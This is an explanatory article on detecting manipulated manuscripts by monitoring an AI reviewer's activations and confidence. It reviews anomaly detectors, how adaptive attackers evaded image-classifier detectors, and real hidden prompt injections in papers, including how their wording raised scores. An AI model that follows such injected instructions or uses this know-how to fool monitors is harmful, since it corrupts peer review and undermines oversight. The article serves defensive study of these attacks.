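# Monitoring a model's activations and confidence to detect manipulated manuscripts

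## What is monitored, and what a detector would have to find

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a scientific manuscript and returns a review with scores or a recommendation. Some are already in official use. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference attached an AI review to every main-track paper that reached full review. A strategic manuscript is a paper that someone has changed to raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the science. One proposed defence, in addition to checking the paper itself, is to record what happens inside the model while it processes each submission and flag those for which the record looks unusual.

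*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the model at desk review, the quick screening before experts see a paper. Software would track the model's confidence and internal activity, and would flag a manuscript as anomalous if it triggers "unusually strong confidence responses driven mainly by surface features". A surface feature is a property of the text, such as tone, framing, length or a cited authority, that can change while the evidence stays the same. A flag would lead to a more conservative preliminary score, extra checks or a human reader, rather than rejection.

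Wang and colleagues measured how much surface features change AI reviewers' scores, but they did not test this alarm. In their experiments on 100 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, rewording the key claims more cautiously, for example, lowered a paper's score by an average of 0.39 points on a ten-point scale. These results show that surface features matter to AI reviewers, but not whether anything inside the model would reveal the manipulation.

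### From a paper to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the paper into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every list by mixing in information from other tokens. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write $\mathbf{x}_{i,j} \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for the activations of token $j$ in text $i$ at one chosen layer, where $d$ is the length of the list. A paper of 10,000 tokens therefore has 10,000 such lists at every layer, too many numbers to inspect by eye.

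After the last layer, the model converts its activations into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. It writes the whole review this way, including the score. Suppose the review has reached the words "Overall rating:" and the model gives "6" a probability of 0.6, "7" a probability of 0.3 and "5" a probability of 0.1. Most software takes only the number that the model prints, but it could instead average the digits, weighted by their probabilities, which here gives 6.2.

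The same trick works when the number to be printed is itself a confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin a confidence value with "0." and then looks at the probabilities $P(d)$ of the ten digits that could come next:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

Adding 0.05 moves each digit to the middle of its interval, so "0.8" counts as 0.85. If the model assigns probability 0.7 to the digit 8, 0.2 to 7 and 0.1 to 9, the confidence is 0.84.

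### Four places to read confidence

A confidence signal is any measure of how sure a model is. *Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts the methods for measuring confidence into four families, based on output probabilities, the model's own statement of its confidence, agreement across repeated samples, and internal states.

Output probabilities take the least computation to monitor. In the example above, the reading is 0.6, the probability the model gave to its score of 6. For an answer of several tokens, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so an answer made of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 also gets 0.6. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta of AI judges (language models that score or compare any kind of answer, AI reviewers included), notes that the method suits a verdict that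 comes first in the output, whereas reasoning models deliberate before they answer. Many commercial interfaces to the leading models also no longer reveal token probabilities. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant can also damage the model's calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right.

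Repeated sampling needs no access to probabilities. If seven out of ten runs of the reviewer on the same paper recommend rejection, the confidence in rejection is 0.7. This takes ten reviews instead of one, and *Jagged Judges* warns that the result still tends towards overconfidence.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tried several wordings, including one that requests a confidence score from 0 to 100 alongside the verdict. Models usually overstate their confidence, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that a stated score can still be better calibrated than the same model's raw token probabilities.

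The last place is the activations themselves, and reading them takes a probe: a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read one property from activations. To build a confidence probe, researchers give the model questions with known answers, store its activations, label each case right or wrong, and fit a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ that best predicts the label. The simplest version in Kramár and colleagues multiplies every token's activations by the weights and averages over the text:

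$$f(S_i) = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_{i,j}$$

Another function then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses such probes at checkpoints while a model is writing a solution to a mathematics problem, to predict whether the solution will be correct.

These readings can contradict one another on the same input. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Probes on the same models' activations still give some information about which answers are correct. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that a model encodes its calibration and its stated confidence along unrelated directions in its activations.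 Wang and colleagues write only of "internal confidence signals" and don't specify which measurement the alarm would use, though the choice could easily change the outcome.

Confidence is harder to check in peer review than in mathematics, because a manuscript has no known correct score. With mathematics problems, one can check whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Human decisions can substitute for a correct score, but a model's high confidence in a score of 6 may only reflect that papers written like the manuscript tend to get a 6.

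### Observing without intervening

Passive monitoring means observing the model at work without changing the input or the model. Wang and colleagues define passive defences more broadly, as those that inspect the input rather than build robustness into the model during design or training, and they include filters that clean the input. The narrower definition is more useful for judging a detector because it excludes stripping invisible text from a PDF, which changes the input, and retraining the reviewer model on deceptive papers. Either may work well, but neither shows whether activations and confidence alone are enough to detect manipulation.

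Probing activations is attractive because a model already computes them to write the review, so only the probe has to be added. Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues work, already runs probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Whoever runs the model can store its activations, but a conference that rents a model through a commercial interface usually gets little more than text.

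### What the detector would be looking for

A clearer explanation or an added experiment raises an AI reviewer's score, but it also improves the paper, so it isn't manipulation. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* counts a change as manipulation when it shifts the evaluator's judgment but not what the evidence supports. Three rather different things meet that definition or come close to it.

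Hidden instructions are the crudest kind of manipulation. The author places a sentence in the file, in white or microscopic type, instructing the AI reviewer to be favourable. Auditors have found real cases in public preprints. The technique is a form of prompt injection, which means placing an instruction in material that a model is asked to process in order to override the user's task. A detector has a specific target here, a string of words that does not belong in a scientific paper.

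An author can manipulate a manuscript by rewriting it, perhaps with the help of another language model, to change how it presents the same data, methods and results. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* notes that this sort of manipulation may contain no discrete malicious string. Every sentence in the rewritten paper could have come from an honest author with a good editor.

Fabricated papers, which report experiments that nobody ran, are even harder to classify, and the same survey treats them as a related failure rather than as manipulation proper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a system called BadScientist, whose invented papers reached acceptance rates of up to 82% from AI reviewers in the most favourable configurations tested (no real conference accepted them). The text of such a paper may show no trace that the work was never done. In a related audit described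 in the same source, auditors looking for hidden methodological failures were right 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone, on a balanced set where guessing would give 50%, and 81.5% of the time once they had the code, logs and other records of the work. If the manuscript contains little of the information needed to detect the problem, activations computed from it are unlikely to supply the rest.

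### Two opposed predictions

What should happen to confidence when an AI reviewer meets one of these papers? One can argue it both ways.

Manipulation may make a paper unfamiliar to the model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, state the general hypothesis that anomalous inputs produce internal behaviour that is a statistical outlier against normal behaviour. If a model is also less confident on unfamiliar inputs, manipulation should lower its confidence. The reviewing model would then spread its probability over more scores and give less consistent scores across runs, and an alarm set to go off at low confidence would catch the paper.

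Surface features may account for much of a reviewer model's confidence. If so, a strategic author who adds features the model responds to, such as a firm tone and a familiar structure, should raise its confidence. An alarm triggered by low confidence would then miss the manipulated paper, while one triggered by high confidence would catch it but also flag good papers that the model is rightly confident about.

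Some early evidence supports the second view. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewritten abstracts raised both the scores and the confidence of AI reviews, and that the rewriting is hard to distinguish from ordinary scientific editing. That confidence is most likely the figure given in the review itself, so the model's activations could still show something different. Outside peer review, *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies phrases associated with higher confidence and lower accuracy. These findings are weak evidence about hidden instructions, which might well be unusual input for a model even if polished prose is not.

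Wang and colleagues side with the second prediction, since their alarm responds to unusually *strong* confidence. The alarm then depends almost entirely on their qualification, "driven mainly by surface features", but a confidence of 0.95 doesn't show what produced it. The obvious way to find out is to neutralise the wording and run the review again, which is no longer passive monitoring. Activations might avoid this problem because they contain far more information than one number. Two papers with the same confidence can have quite different activations, so a failure of the confidence alarm would not by itself rule out the whole approach.

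### Anomaly detectors and trained probes

There are two ways to turn activations into an alarm, and they need different data. An anomaly detector needs only normal examples. Its builder collects a trusted set, which *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes as samples on which the model is known to behave normally, and flags whatever lies far from it. A common measure of "far" is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) computes from the mean $\mu$ of the reference points and their covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how much they vary in each direction and together:

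$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

The covariance rescales the distance to account for how much honest papers vary in each direction. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, independently. A paper five units from the centre along the first direction has a distance of 0.5, which is ordinary. A paper five units from the centre along the second has a distance of 5, and the detector should flag it.

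A trained probe learns weights that separate clean papers from manipulated versions of them, so it needs labelled examples of both. It has the same form as the confidence probe described earlier, but its labels are "clean" and "manipulated" instead of "right" and "wrong". It can detect a faint difference that a general distance would miss, but it may miss an attack unlike those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues describe their alarm as anomaly detection, but the only work they cite for it, *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017), trained a detector on ordinary images and deliberately altered copies of them. Its success is little evidence of how well a detector would work if it had never seen an attack.

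The anomaly detector needs no labels, but it also flags anything unusual, whatever the reason. Johnston and colleagues found this problem in models trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. A detector trained only on Alice's prompts could succeed by detecting the unfamiliar name. With 16 names on each side, detection in one of the two models got worse or did not improve on every task but one. In manuscripts, a detector could similarly react to a rare topic or an author's second-language English.

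### Scoring a detector

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random manipulated paper a higher suspicion score than a random legitimate one. Suppose a detector gives five legitimate papers scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.80, and two manipulated papers scores of 0.35 and 0.90. The manipulated paper at 0.90 scores above all five legitimate ones, and the one at 0.35 scores above three. The manipulated paper therefore scores higher in eight of the ten possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

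Someone has to choose a threshold to use the detector. If it flags papers that score above 0.5, it catches one of the two manipulated papers and also flags the honest paper at 0.80. The false positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs that a detector flags, is then one in five, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.32 catches both manipulated papers but doubles the false positive rate to 40%. The AUROC is 0.8 at either threshold, so an editor cannot use it to work out how many honest authors will come under suspicion.

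By this measure, none of Johnston and colleagues' detectors was effective across all models and tasks. One method, which could also use the unlabelled test inputs, averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. The confidence probes described in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a different task, telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

An AUROC can also fall below 0.5, and the two predictions make that a real possibility. If manipulation raises confidence, an alarm that flags low confidence ranks papers the wrong way round and might score 0.2. Reversing the alarm gives 0.8, but that figure depends on which legitimate papers are in the comparison. The reversed alarm may do well against a random draw of submissions, many of them weak or clumsily written, but could drop back towards 0.5 against strong papers in clear prose.

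## The first detectors, built for image classifiers

Researchers have long used anomaly detectors and trained probes on image classifiers, and they found many of the methods' weaknesses there. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixels and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "lion" or "library". Researchers tested most early detectors on three collections of small pictures: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). The detectors were mainly meant to catch adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer.

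### Why a wrong label can come with high confidence

A classifier ends with the softmax, a function that turns a raw score $z_k$ for each class into a probability:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.88. If its score rises to 6, its probability rises to 0.998. The exponential makes values close to 1 common. Because the probabilities must add up to 1 across the fixed set of classes, a picture that belongs to none of them still gets a label, often with high confidence.

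Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made pictures that look like static or abstract patterns to a person, and classifiers labelled many of them as digits or familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns only what separates the classes from each other. For example, the blue of water and the orange of the animal were enough for one picture to be labelled a starfish. The classifier divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each class, and the real photographs of a class may fill only a small part of its region. A picture deep inside the "starfish" region gets a confident label even if it is nothing like a real photograph of a starfish. An altered photograph can also get a confident wrong label once the change has moved it across a boundary into another class's region.

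Nguyen and colleagues suggested estimating the probability of the picture itself, $p(X)$, and discounting the classifier's confidence when $p(X)$ is low. They could not test the idea because models that estimate $p(X)$ did not yet scale to large photographs. Such models have improved a great deal since, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that they can assign higher probabilities to pictures from a source outside their training data than to normal ones.

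### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest detector uses the confidence anyway. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the probability of the winning class,

$$s(x)=\max_k\, p(y=k\mid x),$$

and treated low values as suspicious. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, this separated CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The level of confidence could be badly misleading while the ranking was still useful. An MNIST classifier gave random noise an average probability of 0.91, yet the AUROC was 0.90, because real digits usually got higher values still.

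They also tried it on text, using a part-of-speech tagger (a model that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on) trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. The AUROC was 0.80 when the foreign text came from tweets, but 0.61 when it came from weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The tagger's average confidence on the weblogs was 0.93. A well-edited strategic manuscript is probably more like the weblogs than the tweets.

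Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial examples to a separate paper, so their results provide little evidence about how their method performs against an opponent who is trying to raise the model's confidence. For ordinary unfamiliar inputs, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the method as a baseline that is not easy to beat.

### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

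Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, went after adversarial examples directly. They assumed that real pictures lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible pictures, and that an alteration pushes a picture off it. Their density estimate compares a picture's activations in the last hidden layer, $\phi(x)$, with those of the training pictures $X_t$ that carry the label $t$ the classifier has just given. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

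$$\hat K(x,X_t)=\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each training picture adds a lot to the density if it is close and almost nothing if it is far away, and $\sigma$ sets how fast its contribution fades with distance. If the classifier labels an altered picture of a cat "truck", the picture's activations should not look quite like those of real trucks, so the density should be low.

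Their other measure uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network's units. Feinman and colleagues ran every picture $T=50$ times with different units off and measured how much the output probabilities $y_1,\dots,y_T$ varied around their average $\bar y$:

$$U(x)=\frac{\lVert y_1\rVert^2+\dots+\lVert y_T\rVert^2}{T}-\lVert\bar y\rVert^2$$

If two runs return (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the average of their squared lengths is 0.66 and the squared length of their average is 0.58. The uncertainty is the difference, 0.08, and it would be zero if the runs agreed exactly. This is like running an AI reviewer several times on one paper, except that the randomness is inside the network.

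A small classifier that combined the two measures reached an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN. It needed altered pictures for training, so it is closer to a trained probe than to a pure anomaly detector.

One attack in their tests kept altering the picture well after the label had changed. On CIFAR-10, the model was more uncertain about the altered picture than the original in only 4% of cases. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained an uncertainty detector on a simpler attack and tried it on this one. The AUROC was 0.03, meaning the detector almost always rated manipulated pictures as less suspicious than unmanipulated ones. Density was a more reliable signal for this attack, falling for 98.8% of the pictures.

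### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Density misses some differences. Ma and colleagues drew a normal point and an adversarial one that each had 50 neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same density. The two points differed in how the neighbours were spread out. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, and in a solid block eight times as many. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates the exponent (2 for the sheet, 3 for the block) from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

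$$\text{dimensionality at }x\;\approx\;\frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1)+\ln(r_k/r_2)+\dots+\ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a value of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1, because the point has empty space around it and then many neighbours at similar distances. Adversarial pictures should have high values, since an alteration can push them off the surface in many directions. The two points in the drawing have values of about 1.5 and 4.4.

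The detector computes this number at every layer and passes the results to a small classifier trained on normal, noisy and adversarial pictures. Against the strongest attack tested, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on all three collections. When Ma and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector, the attack failed at least 95.7% of the time.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) soon undercut that reassurance. It found that attackers could get past the detector without targeting it, by using adversarial examples that the classifier labels with high confidence. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) reported that pictures altered to fool a different network also escaped detection. *GradID* (2025) still uses intrinsic dimensionality, but applies it to gradients, which record how the model's error would change if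 its weights changed.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, brought the Mahalanobis distance into this work. For each class $c$ they computed the mean $\hat\mu_c$ of the training pictures' activations $f(x)$, along with one covariance $\hat\Sigma$ for all the classes together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class, with a minus sign so that higher means more normal:

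$$M(x)=\max_c\;-\,(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)$$

Take a single class and only two activations, with mean zero, variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation between them. The distance is then

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{x_1^2}{4}+\frac{x_2^2}{0.25}}$$

The point (2, 0) lies at distance $\sqrt{4/4}=1$ and the point (0, 2) at distance $\sqrt{4/0.25}=4$, although both have a Euclidean distance of two units from the centre. Their scores are −1 and −16. Adding a second class with the same spread, centred on (0, 3), raises the score of (0, 2) to −4, because that point is only one unit from the new centre.

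Lee and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with SVHN as the unfamiliar pictures. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.90, the plain Mahalanobis score 0.94 and the full method 0.99. The full method also combines several layers, using weights fitted on examples of attacks or unfamiliar pictures, and slightly alters each input before measuring it. A passive alarm could not simply copy these two additions, so 0.94 better reflects what observation alone achieved.

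On adversarial examples from the strongest attack on the same classifier, the full method scored 0.96, compared with 0.82 for local intrinsic dimensionality. When the layer weights came from the simplest attack only, the full method's score dropped slightly to 0.94. Against another attack, the same change lowered its score from 0.92 to 0.78.

Results on larger collections of photographs were uneven. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) rescales every list of activations to the same length before measuring distance, which consistently improved detection across many models. Li and colleagues argue that no such repair can be enough, because the distance only shows whether an input's activations are unusual, and foreign inputs can have ordinary activations. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from trucks without features that distinguish cats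 from dogs, and the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.537. On larger networks, measuring distance only along the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the foreign pictures, and the choice that helped with one collection made detection worse on others.

### Ten detectors against attackers who knew of them

Before the last two methods appeared, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten detectors from seven papers, including both of Feinman and colleagues' measures. They first tested the detectors against an attacker who did not know about them but used a stronger attack than most of the original papers had. Six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had reported. The table gives the results for five of them.

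| Detector | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | caught 98.5% | caught 70%, with 40% false positives |
| Network reading inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | – | caught 81%, with 28% false positives |
| Simple classifiers on compressed inner-layer activations (first stage) | caught 62%, with 37% false positives | caught 56%, with 40% false positives |
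| Kernel density | worked | failed |
| Dropout uncertainty | caught 75% | caught 95% |

The detector by Metzen and colleagues matters most here because Wang and colleagues cite it for their manuscript alarm. It caught 99% of simple attacks.

Kernel density failed as a detector on photographs because 80% of the altered pictures had a higher density than their originals. Feinman and colleagues, using a different version of the same attack and a different network, had found that density fell for 92% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Manipulation therefore did not consistently raise or lower density.

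Another detector looked for unusual patterns in the pixels. Carlini and Wagner traced its success on MNIST digits to the images' borders, which are almost always pure black, whereas typical attacks leave faint traces there. On photographs, they found no detectable difference between original and attacked images. Johnston and colleagues' detectors also relied on an incidental feature when they picked up the names in the prompts.

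Carlini and Wagner could evade all ten detectors when they knew how each one worked, and on CIFAR-10 the changes they made to the images were too small to see. Dropout uncertainty was the hardest to evade. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time, but on photographs it needed changes about five times as large. They called dropout uncertainty the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken. Keeping the details secret helped little. An attacker who knew only the type of detector, and developed the attack on a copy trained on other data, evaded the extra-class detector in 98% of attempts on digits.

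They concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from normal pictures, and they set out how to test future detectors. An evaluation should use the strongest known attacks, include attackers who know the defence, and go beyond MNIST. It should also report the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned advice of this kind into a checklist, but warned that an evaluation can tick every item and still be incomplete. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) again argued that a defence needs a strong test against attacks designed for it. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of AI agents still use a fixed attack, and most published evaluations leave out false positive rates.

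### Why detection may be no easier than classification

Many researchers turned to detection because classifying altered pictures correctly had proved hard, and noticing that something was wrong seemed easier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that the two tasks are closely related. A detector in the proof is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the original picture correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or refuses.

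From such a detector one can build a classifier that never refuses and withstands changes of up to $\epsilon/2$. Run the detector on the picture, and if it gives a label, use that. If it refuses, search all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that one. The search is bound to succeed, because the unaltered original is within $\epsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from the original, and within that distance every label the detector gives is correct. If $\beta$ is the detector's worst-case error rate, the new classifier does no worse at half the distance:

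$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}=\beta\quad\Rightarrow\quad R^{\epsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}\le\beta$$

The proof requires the distance to be a true metric, so that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. A false alarm on an unaltered picture counts as an error. The search may also need an impractical amount of computation, so the result does not provide a usable classifier.

The theorem gives a way to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Ma and colleagues' results on MNIST implied at least 99% accuracy under attack, while the best known classifier managed 72%. For Lee and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 81% and 59%. Either these papers contained an unclaimed breakthrough in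 robust classification, or their detection results would not survive a better attack. Tramèr leans towards the second explanation, mainly because most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks. The detection results could hold without such a breakthrough if unlimited computation made robust classification much easier, but the evidence he cites suggests that the main limit is a lack of data.

### From pictures to papers

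The theorem doesn't apply directly to peer review. One could measure the distance between two versions of a paper by counting the words inserted, deleted or replaced, which is a true metric. But a rewritten paper may be thousands of words away from its original, and other honest papers within that distance deserve a different score. An image detector in Tramèr's survey had the same problem. Its reported robustness covered changes larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest different digit, which is enough for an attacker to turn a 3 into an 8.

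Someone writing a strategic manuscript also has more freedom than someone altering a photograph, who has to keep the change invisible. A reviewer never sees the earlier draft, so the author can change every sentence as long as the result still reads like a paper.

The larger difficulty is that editing a paper to sound like successful papers may well move it towards normal data, whereas Feinman, Ma and their colleagues all expected manipulation to push an input away. In the two-dimensional example above, let the points be papers and the centre be the average of accepted ones. An honest but clumsy paper at (0, 2) has a distance of 4. If its author polishes it and it moves to (0, 0.5), the distance falls to 1. A threshold of 3 would flag the honest draft but not the strategic version. These detectors are still better suited to finding hidden instructions, which stand out from scientific prose.

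Changing the formula is unlikely to solve this. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments on language models, results from the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with results from a quite different measure, which compares the density of points around an activation with the density around its neighbours. Datasets that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others, and performance depended on how well a straight boundary could separate normal from anomalous activations.

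## Hidden instructions in submitted papers

Hidden instructions should be the easiest kind of manipulation to spot. Authors have put them in real manuscripts, and several research groups have measured how the instructions affect AI reviewers' scores.

### Cases and rules

In July 2025, 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv turned out to contain invisible text requesting a favourable review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes four types of such text, from a one-line demand to a detailed evaluation framework. One author planned to withdraw their paper, while another defended the text as a test of whether reviewers were breaking the rules by using AI. Several institutions opened investigations, according to *AI Manipulation of the Peer Review Process*.

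Lin rejects that defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests, and a real trap only has to leave a trace in the review. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested a trap that told the model to mention an irrelevant theorem, which would expose the reviewer's use of AI without asking for a better score. It worked in 35% of reviews by GPT-4o and, on a smaller set of papers, in 99% of reviews by o3, a reasoning model from the same company.

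The best-documented journal case is from autumn 2026. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reported that the Taylor & Francis journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* had published an article in October that still contained instructions to AI reviewers. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, had raised the matter publicly. The publisher investigated and retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies, according to *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (Times Higher Education, 2026). *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) reports that the authors confirmed they had hidden a prompt in the data-availability statement of a revised version of the manuscript.

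Wang and colleagues' alarm would run at desk review. If the first submission contained no hidden instructions, the alarm would have found nothing, so a journal would have to repeat the check on every revision.

Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University, found another case by searching a preprint's PDF for the word "Ignore". As Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) describes, the search led to a tiny text box inside a figure, with a request for a balanced but ultimately good review. The journal version does not have the box.

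The ICLR conference classed hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct in its 2026 policy, and guidelines in South Korea also ban them, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). The rules are less clear elsewhere. Tomorrow's Publisher cites a survey of 194 researchers, reviewers and editors that concluded that existing misconduct rules do not clearly cover manipulation aimed at AI.

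### What hidden instructions do to a score

A crude command may have no effect. Collu and colleagues took five prompts from the 2025 preprints and inserted each into two papers that ICLR had rejected. They asked GPT-4o for reviews, using four reviewing prompts ten times each. The scores did not change measurably (p = 0.83, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large 83% of the time).

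GPT-4o was already giving these rejected papers about 8 out of 10, which left little room for the scores to rise. That can't be the whole explanation, because stronger prompts did raise them. Collu and colleagues wrote text that looked like part of the reviewer's own request rather than an order to override it. Their best version raised GPT-4o's average score across 26 rejected papers from 7.93 to 9.79. On two of those papers, it raised o3's average from 6.40 to 9.39, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's only from 7.23 to 7.78.

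Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, adapted 15 known ways of misleading language models to peer review and tried them on 13 models. Their 200 documents were 170 real ICLR 2025 submissions, most of them rejected, and 30 blank conference templates with no scientific content. Their headline result is a decision flip rate of up to 86.26% in open models. The results table labels the same number as a rise in the acceptance rate. The two measures differ slightly because a paper that flips from acceptance to rejection lowers the acceptance rate.

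That number is for Mistral Small. For the other open models, the most effective strategy against each raised acceptance by 82 percentage points for Gemma 3, 67 for Falcon 3, 48 for DeepSeek-R1, 47 for gpt-oss, 39 for Llama 3.1, 38 for Qwen3 and 35 for Tulu 3. The largest rises for the commercial models were 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and zero for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Sahoo and colleagues tested the commercial models on only 50 documents, so one changed decision moves the rate by about two points.

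Picking the best of 15 strategies also makes the attacks look more reliable than they are. Three of the strategies made Mistral Small accept fewer papers, and invented expert endorsements lowered Gemma 3's paper scores by almost 4 points out of 35.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that includes newer models. It adds one short, crude command to the start of each of 898 papers from three conferences. A person looking at the page would see a harmless line of text instead of the command. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three conferences for papers that the model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the command.

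| Model | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12–59% | 12–58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10–20% | 7–8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75–77% | 65–71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 74–79% | 63–71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29–46% | 27–46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36–78% | 25–68% |

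OpenAI's models became much more resistant between 2024 and 2026, while Google's small models hardly changed. Even the low figures may be too high, because Li and colleagues counted every rise without subtracting the falls, and some rises could be ordinary variation between two reviews.

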